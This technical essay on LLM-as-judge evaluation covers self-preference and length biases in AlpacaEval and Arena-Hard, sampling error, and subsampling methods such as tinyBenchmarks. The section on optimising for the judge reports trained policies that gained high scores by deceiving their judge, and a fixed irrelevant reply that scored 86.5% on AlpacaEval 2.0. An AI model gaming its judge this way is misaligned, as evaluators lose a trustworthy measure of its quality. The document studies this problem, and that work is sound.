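A judge may also favour answers it wrote itself, which researchers call self-preference. Dubois and colleagues checked for this by having three models judge the same leaderboard. The table shows length-controlled win rates, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model in every column.

| Evaluated model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Mistral Large as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
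|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.4 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| Mistral Large | 32.7 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2 | 34.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 28.9 | 16.7 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, and Mistral Large ranked itself below both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude.

The scores still show signs of self-preference. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Mistral Large raised its own score by 12.8 points and those of the other three models ranked below the reference by an average of 6.9. Claude raised its own score by 2.9 points and lowered those of the other three by an average of 5.6. The two judges therefore favoured their own outputs by about 6 and 8.5 points respectively, relative to the other models. The ranking stayed the same because most of the models were far apart,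 but a bias of this size could easily reverse the order of two models only a few points apart.

AlpacaEval's documentation treats self-preference as a smaller problem than length because the bias is weaker than one might expect and mostly affects one model on the leaderboard. It bases the second claim on the observation that training a model on the judge's outputs doesn't seem to raise that model's win rate as much. The argument has some merit, because GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and reference in version 2.0, so a general preference for its own answers lowers every other model's win rate. If the effect is equally strong against every model, their order stays the same.

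An automated judge's agreement with people will vary across models if the judge also favours models that resemble it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* found that GPT-4 Turbo, as Arena-Hard's judge, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Combining its judgements with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the difference.

### Separating self-preference from quality

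A judge that prefers its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may really be better in 70% of cases. The win rate alone can't distinguish the two. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference. A strong model therefore gets no penalty for writing good answers, but the method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the gold judgments.

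Tasks with a verifiable answer avoid that dependence, because a judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one can't be responding to quality. But the judge may be unable to solve the problem, in which case it might have chosen the same wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours a similarly inferior answer from another model of about the same ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

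Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate models' selections instead of their generated text, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges weren't told who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. When selections of equal quality were labelled, the judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, even if the label was false.

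AlpacaEval doesn't tell its judge which model wrote an answer, so labels can't bias the verdicts. Any self-preference must come from features of the text, such as phrasing, structure and choice of content. Related models may share these features. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, or models that behave similarly, as well as their own output.

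### Eight models judging medical answers

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to have different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 620 physicians' questions that Feng and colleagues had used. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were anonymized and presented in random order.

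For each answer, the researchers took the average place it received from the seven other judges and subtracted the place it received from the model that wrote it:

answer rank bias = average place from outside judges − place from own judge

If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is +2. Both are ranking the same answer, so its quality cannot directly cause the difference.

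All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The two middle columns below are calculated from the published biases and win rates.

| Judge | Comparisons won by own answer, in its own ranking (%) | Average place from itself | Average place from the others | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
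| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The win rates alone would have been misleading about self-preference, because they also depend on how good the answers are. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30% of comparisons, but the other judges rated its answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own in 99% of comparisons, largely because its answers were good, and the other judges also ranked them first overall.

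Opus 5's measured bias of 0.97 places is close to the maximum. The other judges already placed its answers second on average, so the bias could hardly have exceeded one place. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to move up. The outside judges aren't neutral either, because each one ranks its own answer higher and so pushes the other seven down. If every judge did this equally, the measured bias would be inflated by one seventh, and the true shift would be about 1.07 places instead of 1.22.

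Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt made little difference. The bias was then 1.26 places on 100 random questions. On another 200 questions, revealing the authors' names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. This differs from what Chae and colleagues found with explicit labels, perhaps because a model doesn't always treat its product name as referring to itself. The small change is consistent with their other finding that most self-preference under ordinary conditions comes from the text.

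The same judges also ranked longer answers higher. Among answers to the same question, those twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the judge, the author and the order of presentation. That is slightly more than the average effect of self-preference. Some of this difference may not be bias, because the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so a judge might sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did. This can happen if a model has knowledge the others lack and uses it both to write and to judge. But in Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers while physicians ranked them last, so superior knowledge is not a good general explanation for self-preference.

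### Raising the score by optimising for the judge

These biases matter more once developers use judges' scores to choose or train their models. Suppose that, among ordinary models, 80% of the variance in scores comes from quality and 20% from features that the judge overrates, with the two independent and normally distributed. Although the correlation between score and quality is then √0.8, or about 0.89, if a developer tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score, a fifth of its expected lead over the average comes from the overrated features. Training on the scores can do more damage, because it can produce answers unlike those of any ordinary model, and the 80% figure no longer holds for them.

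AlpacaEval's leaderboard showed signs of this in March 2024. Three preference-trained open models wrote answers averaging 2,200 to 2,600 characters, while Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 averaged about 1,400. Each of the three dropped eight places under length control. One of them, a Mistral model trained by Snorkel, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus. After the correction, it had 30.0% and Claude had 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places.

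Dubois and colleagues write that this is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. The exploitation needn't have been deliberate, because preference training data often reward longer answers. A developer who never looked at AlpacaEval could have ended up with the same kind of model.

Feuer and colleagues measured what else changes during preference training. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different set of example answers, and trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better answer in a pair. They then compared the models' Arena-Hard scores with their scores on tests that have known answers.

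| Initial training data | Arena-Hard, before → after DPO | World knowledge, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The judge's scores rose in all three cases, while world knowledge scores fell by one to two points. Some of the improvement may be real, because the Magpie model's safety score also rose by five points. But that model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, and this score alone would not have shown that the model answered fewer factual questions correctly.

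Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used scores from small judge models as the reward for training other models, called policies. They trained the judges on ratings from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard of quality. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first.

Policies trained against the judges that didn't reason soon got nearly perfect scores from them, while the large model's ratings eventually fell, the usual sign that a policy has learned to exploit its judge. For policies trained against reasoning judges, the large model's ratings rose too. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one such policy, they found that it consistently got its high ratings by misleading the judge.

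The deception also worked on Arena-Hard v2, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had not been used to train the policies. During training, one policy's judge rated answers individually and the other's compared them in pairs. The scores below include style control.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
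| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the single-answer judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

A small model from 2024 thus scored almost as well as o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025. Style control didn't prevent this because it corrects only for length and markdown. Length control has the same limitation. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fixed reply unrelated to any instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

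Testing the judges on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problems that appeared when policies were trained against them. Before that training, Liu and colleagues measured each small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, using Krippendorff's alpha. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason but had a written list of criteria for each instruction reached 0.90, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 0.86. Policies trained against the first judge ended up with poor ratings from gpt-oss-120b, while the Llama policy trained against the second fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

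## The error from scoring a random part of the test set

Sampling error comes from which instructions happen to be in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows, whereas a judge's biases affect the win rate no matter how many instructions it scores. The size of the sampling error also depends on what the win rate is meant to estimate.

### The full-set score and the wider population

Someone who scores a model on 200 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions may want to estimate its full-set score, the win rate it would have had on all 805, for example to see where it would stand on the leaderboard. They may instead want to know how the model does on instructions of this kind in general, including ones that aren't in the test set, in which case the 805 are themselves only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions this way, as random draws from an infinite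 and unseen "super-population".

The standard error for the wider population is the simpler of the two. Let σ be the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. The sum of n independent verdicts has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The standard error of the win rate is therefore

SE = σ / √n

If the judge scores each comparison as either a win or a loss, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. σ is highest at a win rate of 50%, where it is 0.5, and falls to 0.3 at 10% or 90%.

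The error in estimating the full-set score is smaller, because a subsample never contains the same instruction twice. Each win in the subsample leaves one fewer win among the remaining instructions, so the draws partly balance each other. Let N be the size of the full set and c the covariance between two draws. Anyone who draws all N instructions always gets the same total, so the variance of that total must be zero:

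Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −σ² / (N − 1)

The mean of n draws has variance [nσ² + n(n − 1)c] / n². Substituting c and taking the square root gives

SE (full set) = (σ / √n) · √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The second factor is called the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 for a small subsample and reaches 0 when n = N. For a 50% win rate with yes-or-no verdicts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

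| Instructions scored | Error for the wider population | Error for the full-set score |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured score, so a model that scores 50% on 100 random instructions could have a full-set score of 41% or 59%.

The correction is small for 50 or 100 instructions but large for 400. These formulas hold only for random subsamples, not for the first 200 instructions in the file or a set chosen to predict the full score.

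The standard errors on AlpacaEval's leaderboard treat its 805 instructions as a sample from a wider population of instructions. For version 1.0, AlpacaEval's documentation lists Vicuna 13B with a win rate of 70.4% and a standard error of 1.6 points, and GPT-4 with 95.3% and 0.7 points. Both errors match σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across instructions and n is the number of instructions. Lushtaku and colleagues found similar errors for newer models by resampling the instructions. Olmo 3 7B, for example, won 44% of its comparisons, with a 95% interval from 41% to 47%.

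Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the finite-population correction on real evaluation results. One dataset was GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems, many of which are variants of the same template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which leave out the correction, contained the model's score on the whole pool 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Qiu also used earlier results to predict how much the error would grow if the problems came from fewer templates. Without the correction, these predictions were wrong by 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and by 25% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks.

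### What the standard error leaves out

AlpacaEval's instructions come from five earlier test sets and aren't a random sample of everything users ask. The 1.8 points in the table measure how much the win rate would vary with another 805 instructions drawn from the same five sources in the same proportions. Using different sources could change the win rate more.

Instructions from one source tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent one would. In the simplest case, this multiplies the variance by the design effect,

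1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of instructions per source and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same source. In Qiu's results, the typical correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.034. But AlpacaEval has an average of 161 instructions per source, so even this small correlation would multiply the variance by 6.4 and raise the standard error from 1.8 points to about 4.5. This is an illustration and not an estimate, since AlpacaEval's sources may be more or less alike than code repositories.

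The effect can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. In Qiu's maths data, drawing the 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the target only 51% of the time.

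The evaluated model's randomness is another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes between data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The zero in the table above applies to one fixed set of answers. If the model writes new answers, its score on all 805 instructions will change a little.

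A researcher can reduce prediction noise by having the judge score several answers to each instruction and averaging the verdicts. In Miller's example with yes-or-no scores, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and no number of extra answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve it. If each verdict costs the same, it is therefore better to score all 805 instructions once before collecting second answers.

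### Comparing two models on the same instructions

Most people who run AlpacaEval want to know which of two models is better. When both models answer the same instructions, part of the sampling error cancels. For example, if the reference model's answers happen to be weak on many of the chosen instructions, both models win more often, and the difference between their win rates changes less than the win rates themselves.

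Let r be the correlation between the two models' verdicts across instructions. The variance of the difference on a single instruction is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B

If both models have the same σ, this equals 2σ²(1 − r). The variance of the average difference over n instructions is then 2σ²(1 − r)/n, and its standard error is

SE (difference) = √(2σ²(1 − r) / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the threshold half the time. To be detected with 80% probability, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The smallest difference that a test can detect with 80% power is therefore 2.8 · √(2σ²(1 − r)/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives the following values in percentage points:

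| Instructions scored | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 28.0 | 19.8 | 12.5 |

The column for r = 0 also applies when each model gets its own random subsample, because nothing then cancels.

The correlation, r, varies between pairs of models, and a researcher can calculate it from the two models' verdicts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the effect of pairing on tests with right and wrong answers. Across 40 comparisons between models of similar size, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. This factor is roughly 1/(1 − r), so r was typically a little above 0.5. Two checkpoints from the same training run probably have a higher correlation, because they give similar answers.

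AlpacaEval stores its verdicts for each instruction, so a team can compare a new model with an old one on the same 200 instructions without paying to judge the old model again, if it uses the same judge and reference model. If the team only wants the difference between the two full-set scores, it could instead subtract the old model's known full-set score from the new model's score on the subsample. The variance per instruction would then be σ², compared with 2σ²(1 − r) for the paired comparison, so pairing gives a smaller error only if r is above 0.5.

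A subsample is more likely to show which model would lead on the full set than the detectable differences suggest, because the finite-population correction applies and no significance test is needed. With r = 0.5, a model that leads by 5 points on all 805 instructions would also lead on about 95% of random subsamples of 200, 86% of subsamples of 100 and 77% of subsamples of 50. With a 2-point lead, the figures fall to 74%, 66% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

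### How many instructions would be enough?

Turning the formula round gives the number of instructions needed to detect a difference δ:

n = 2.8² · 2σ²(1 − r) / δ²

Miller uses an equivalent formula in a worked example where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 0.5, and the aim is to detect a difference of 3 points. The result is 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. But the example uses 1/9 as the variance of the paired difference, which doesn't follow from those assumptions. Each model's variance is 1/12, so the paired variance is 2 × 1/12 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/12, and the correct result is about 727 questions.

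For a judge that only picks winners, the advice to use at least 1,000 instructions is still not too cautious. When win rates are near 50%, σ is 0.5, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,180 instructions, 2.7 times as many as AlpacaEval has.

Power calculators can give the wrong sample size if the user mixes formulas for separate and paired samples. Kotawala describes a shortcut that corrects for pairing but counts the variance of only one model, so it halves the required number of questions. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028, and a team that relied on it would have much less power than it thought. Kotawala also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but that formula does subtract the covariance between the two models.

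### Probability-valued verdicts

AlpacaEval 2.0's verdicts are probabilities between 0 and 1, which usually reduces the sampling error. For a given average verdict p, the standard deviation σ is largest, at √(p(1 − p)), when every verdict is exactly 0 or 1. A researcher should therefore calculate σ from the actual verdicts instead of using this formula.

The five verdicts 0.95, 0.55, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.15 have a standard deviation of 0.33. Rounding them to wins and losses raises it to 0.49. If the judge's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation would be 0.29, and the standard error for the wider population would be 1.0 point with 805 instructions and 2.0 points with 200. Yes-or-no verdicts would need about three times as many instructions for the same precision.

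The reduction is smaller for a real judge that is nearly certain about most comparisons. A judge that always gives probabilities of 0.01 or 0.99 has almost the same σ as one that only picks winners. Probabilities near 0.5 reduce σ most, but they also bring the win rates of two models closer together, so a smaller standard error doesn't guarantee that the judge can distinguish the models better. That depends on the size of the gap between the win rates relative to the gap's standard error.

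Rounding can also change what the win rate estimates. Miller warns of a similar effect when researchers lower a model's sampling temperature to make its answers less random. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance from the choice of questions, and in another it also shifts the expected score from 67% to 75%.

### Length-controlled win rates

The length-controlled win rate averages a regression's predictions rather than the verdicts themselves, so σ/√n is not its standard error. Some of its error comes from estimating how strongly length affects the verdicts.

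Ordinary linear regression shows roughly how much this can matter. The variance of a prediction at equal length is the regression's leftover variance per instruction, divided by n and multiplied by

1 + (mean of the length term / its standard deviation)²

If a model's answers are on average as long as the reference answers, the second part is zero and the adjustment doesn't reduce precision. If the average length term is one standard deviation from zero, the variance doubles, and the team needs twice as many instructions for the same precision. But the regression also explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which reduces the leftover variance. AlpacaEval's penalty on large length effects makes the estimate more stable too, but adds some bias.

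A small subsample is especially risky for a model that nearly always writes longer or shorter answers than the reference model, because 50 instructions may include only a few pairs of answers with similar lengths.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but it is a practical choice for a more complicated estimate such as the length-controlled win rate. The researcher draws instructions at random with replacement, refits the model's regression, calculates the win rate and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these win rates estimates the standard error. When comparing two models, the researcher should use the same instructions for both regressions in each repetition, so that the shared error cancels.

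### AlpacaEval's own study of sample size

AlpacaEval's developers studied how many instructions it takes to tell models apart. For each pair of models on a short version of the leaderboard, they drew random instructions and recorded how many it took for a paired t-test to give a p-value below 0.05. Fifty were enough for most pairs, and 150 were enough for 74 of the 78. They concluded that a quarter of the test set would be enough for models separated by similar gaps.

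That condition matters because the gaps were very large. The documentation lists nine models from the short leaderboard, with win rates from 15.2% for an early OpenAI model to 95.3% for GPT-4. Of their 36 pairs, 30 are more than 14 points apart, and half are more than 30. By the formula for paired differences, 100 instructions are usually enough to detect gaps of that size. But Guanaco 65B and Vicuna 13B had win rates of 71.8% and 70.4%. If r is 0.5, detecting that 1.4-point difference at that level takes more than 8,000 instructions.

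The study's criterion was also more lenient than 80% power. At the sample size where a typical p-value reaches 0.05, a new sample has only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result. Reaching 80% takes about twice as many instructions, or roughly 100 and 300 instead of the study's 50 and 150.

All of this applies to version 1.0, and the developers warn that they haven't updated the analysis. Version 2.0's stronger reference model and probability-valued verdicts have probably made some pairs easier to separate and others harder, so we can't assume the old sample sizes are still right.

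### Close competitors

Kotawala applied the paired formula to public leaderboards where the models' scores are closer together. The method divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. If the ratio is below 1, the gap is considered unresolved.

The first dataset compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, giving 40 pairwise comparisons. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, or six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject. AlpacaEval has only a fifteenth as many instructions as MMLU-Pro has questions.

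An unresolved gap may still be real, and may even be statistically significant. A ratio of 1 requires an observed gap of 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. On the HellaSwag benchmark, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. One version of the significance test gave p = 0.049 and another gave 0.054, while the ratio was only about one half. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models the ratio contains no more information than the p-value. The ratio is mainly useful for showing how much larger a test would have to be to resolve the gap.

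The data were right and wrong answers, not a judge's preferences, but the same formula works for any per-instruction score. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for judged comparisons in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). If one of two models does better in 55% of the comparisons that distinguish them, it takes 1,012 to 1,372 instructions to show this, because both models often get the same verdict against the reference model.

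### Are normal approximations good enough?

The intervals and power calculations above assume that an average of many verdicts follows a normal distribution. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against this assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated yes-or-no results for models whose true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and the results were worse with 3, 10 or 30 questions. Bootstrap intervals also failed on small samples.

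The problem is worst near 0 and 100%, where many models end up when the reference model is much stronger or weaker than they are. If a model wins 2 of 50 comparisons, the normal approximation gives an interval from −1% to 9%, which includes impossible negative win rates. If the model wins none, the interval has no width, even though 50 losses don't prove that it could never win.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate win rate instead of at the measured win rate. For 2 wins in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 13%. Near 50%, the Wilson and normal intervals are almost the same. For 50 wins in 100, the normal interval is 40.2% to 59.8% and the Wilson interval is 40.4% to 59.6%. With 100 comparisons, the normal interval covers a true win rate of 50% about 94% of the time, so the average coverage of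 92.5% in the simulations partly reflects the extreme scores.

The Wilson interval is designed for yes-or-no verdicts and doesn't directly apply to probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for comparisons between two models on the same questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

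Miller recommends normal approximations for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that they work with thousands. Kotawala simulated paired tests with 500 questions. The false positive rates were within 1.1 points of the intended 5%, and the ordinary paired test had a median power of 79%, where the formula predicted 80%. The normal approximation is therefore a minor concern with all 805 instructions, and with 200 if the win rate is not extreme. With 50, a better interval is worth using, although it will still be very wide.

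### What a subsample saves

The case for subsampling was strongest when judges were expensive. The table's prices for crowd workers and GPT-4 come from AlpacaEval's documentation, and those for the other judges come from Lushtaku and colleagues (2026).

| Judge | Per 1,000 comparisons | All 805 | Subsample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $300 | $241.50 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4, version 1.0's judge | $13.60 | $10.95 | $2.72 |
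| Qwen3.5 122B | $4.16 | $3.35 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with AlpacaEval's prompt | $0.38 | $0.31 | $0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.05 |

The 2026 prices are based on Chatbot Arena instructions, so they would differ somewhat for answers of another length. With GPT-5.4 nano, scoring 200 instructions instead of 805 saves 23 cents and doubles the standard error for the wider population. That saving is too small to justify the larger error in a single comparison between two finished models.

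The evaluated model also has to write the answers, which can now cost more than judging them. Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens and output costs $10 per million tokens. Ignoring the cost of reading the instructions, 805 answers cost about $4.00 and 200 cost $1.00. If the model reasons at length and produces 5,000 tokens per instruction, the costs are about $40 and $10. A subsample saves this money only if the team chooses it before generating the answers.

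Subsampling therefore still makes sense when people do the judging, when the evaluated model is expensive to run, or when a team tests many versions of a model. A team can also begin with 200 instructions and score the other 605 only if the result is unclear. Testing at the 5% level both times raises the probability of a false positive to about 9%, but requiring p < 0.025 each time keeps it below 5%. Checking after every new verdict requires a much stricter threshold, which raised the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15 in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro analysis.

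Testing many versions also inflates the best score, as it does on Chatbot Arena. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the best score on 200 instructions will be about 4.7 points above their average by chance, compared with 2.3 points on all 805.

The team can correct this by using the subsample only to choose finalists. It scores all 20 checkpoints on the same 200 random instructions, then scores the top three on the other 605 and bases its final estimates only on those new verdicts. This excludes the lucky verdicts that helped a checkpoint reach the final, and each finalist's win rate has a standard error of about 2.0 points for the wider population of instructions. The best checkpoint may miss the final, but this is likely only if several others are nearly as good. The procedure takes 5,815 comparisons instead of 16,100. With GPT-5.4 nano as judge and 5,000 tokens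 per answer, it costs about $290 instead of $810, and nearly all of the saving comes from generating fewer answers.

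## Choosing which instructions to score

A random subsample can overstate a model's win rate if it contains too many instructions on which the model happens to do well. Scoring more instructions reduces this error, but choosing them carefully might reduce it as much with fewer instructions. Stored verdicts on earlier models show which groups of instructions tend to produce the same result for a given model. A researcher could score one instruction from each group instead of several that give nearly the same information.

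### Sampling from every source

Stratified sampling divides the test set into groups and draws at random within each, so no group can be overrepresented by chance. A sample of 100 from AlpacaEval, drawn in proportion to its five sources, would have 31 instructions from Self-Instruct, 23 from Open Assistant, 20 from Koala, 16 from Anthropic's data and 10 from Vicuna.

Stratifying the sample helps little unless win rates differ a lot between groups. Suppose a model's win rates on five equally large sources were 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. With yes-or-no verdicts, the differences between sources would make up 2% of the total variance, so stratifying by source would reduce the standard error by about 1%.

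Stratifying a random sample by difficulty can give more accurate estimates than plain random sampling. *cua-speedrun* (2026) estimated nine agents' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 32 tasks. The average error was 5.95 points with plain random sampling and 5.08 with stratified sampling.

### One instruction per cluster

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, represent each instruction by the list of scores that earlier models received on it. K-means clustering then groups instructions with similar lists, using one cluster for each instruction the researcher plans to score. The researcher scores only the instruction closest to each cluster's centre and weights the result by the cluster's share of the test set.

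Here is a toy test set of six instructions. The verdicts are probabilities, as in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the researcher doesn't know the last column in advance.

| Instruction | Earlier model A | Earlier model B | Earlier model C | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
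| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Instructions 1 to 4 form one cluster, and 5 and 6 form the other. The first cluster's average list is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which is exactly instruction 2. Instructions 5 and 6 are equally close to their centre, so either will do. If the researcher scores the new model on 2 and 5, the estimate is

4/6 × 0.6 + 2/6 × 0.2 = 0.467

The win rate on all six is 45%, so the estimate is less than two points too high. An estimate from a random pair would typically be off by about 14 points.

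### Item response theory

The designers of standardised exams such as the SAT use item response theory (IRT) to estimate the abilities of people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions. Applied to AlpacaEval, the theory gives the probability that model l beats the reference model on instruction i:

P(l wins on i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α_i · θ_l − β_i))

The model's ability is θ_l, the instruction's difficulty is β_i, and α_i measures how strongly the result depends on ability. If an instruction has α = 2 and β = 1, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of winning and a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance, so the instruction separates them well. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the chances are 52% and 48%, so the instruction hardly separates them. In practice, θ and α are lists of several numbers, because models can have different strengths.

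The formula predicts wins and losses, but AlpacaEval 2.0's verdicts are probabilities. Polo and colleagues therefore count every verdict above a cutoff as a win, and set the cutoff so that the overall share of wins matches the average verdict. This roughly preserves the average but no longer shows which comparisons were nearly ties.

The clustering can use the fitted α and β instead of the lists of scores. Each instruction then has at most 16 numbers, however many earlier models there are, and accidental patterns in old verdicts should affect the clusters less.

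IRT can also fill in the instructions that nobody scored. The researcher keeps α and β fixed, finds the ability that best explains the new model's verdicts on n scored instructions, and predicts its results on the others. With N instructions in total, the estimated win rate is

filled-in estimate = (sum of actual verdicts + sum of predicted probabilities) / N

If the judge scores 100 of the 805 instructions, predictions account for 88% of this estimate. It varies little from one subset to another but can be badly wrong if the IRT model is wrong. The weighted subset has the opposite weakness, so Polo and colleagues combine the two:

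combined estimate = λ · (weighted subset) + (1 − λ) · (filled-in estimate)

λ = b² / (v + b²)

Here b is the typical error of the IRT predictions, measured on earlier models left out of the fit, and v is the variance of the weighted subset's estimate. For clustered subsets they set v to σ²/(4n), which assumes that clustering halves the standard error. If b is two percentage points and σ² is 0.1, λ rises from 0.62 with 100 instructions to 0.86 with 400, so the estimate depends less on predictions as the judge scores more instructions.

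### The test on AlpacaEval 2.0

*tinyBenchmarks* seems to be the first study of such methods to include AlpacaEval 2.0. It used stored verdicts on 100 models. In one test, the researchers split the models at random into four parts, fitted everything on three and estimated the win rates of the fourth, rotating the parts. In another, they fitted on the older 75% of models and tested on the newest 25%, which covered about two months of releases. With 100 instructions, the best methods estimated the win rate on all 805 to within about 2 points on average.

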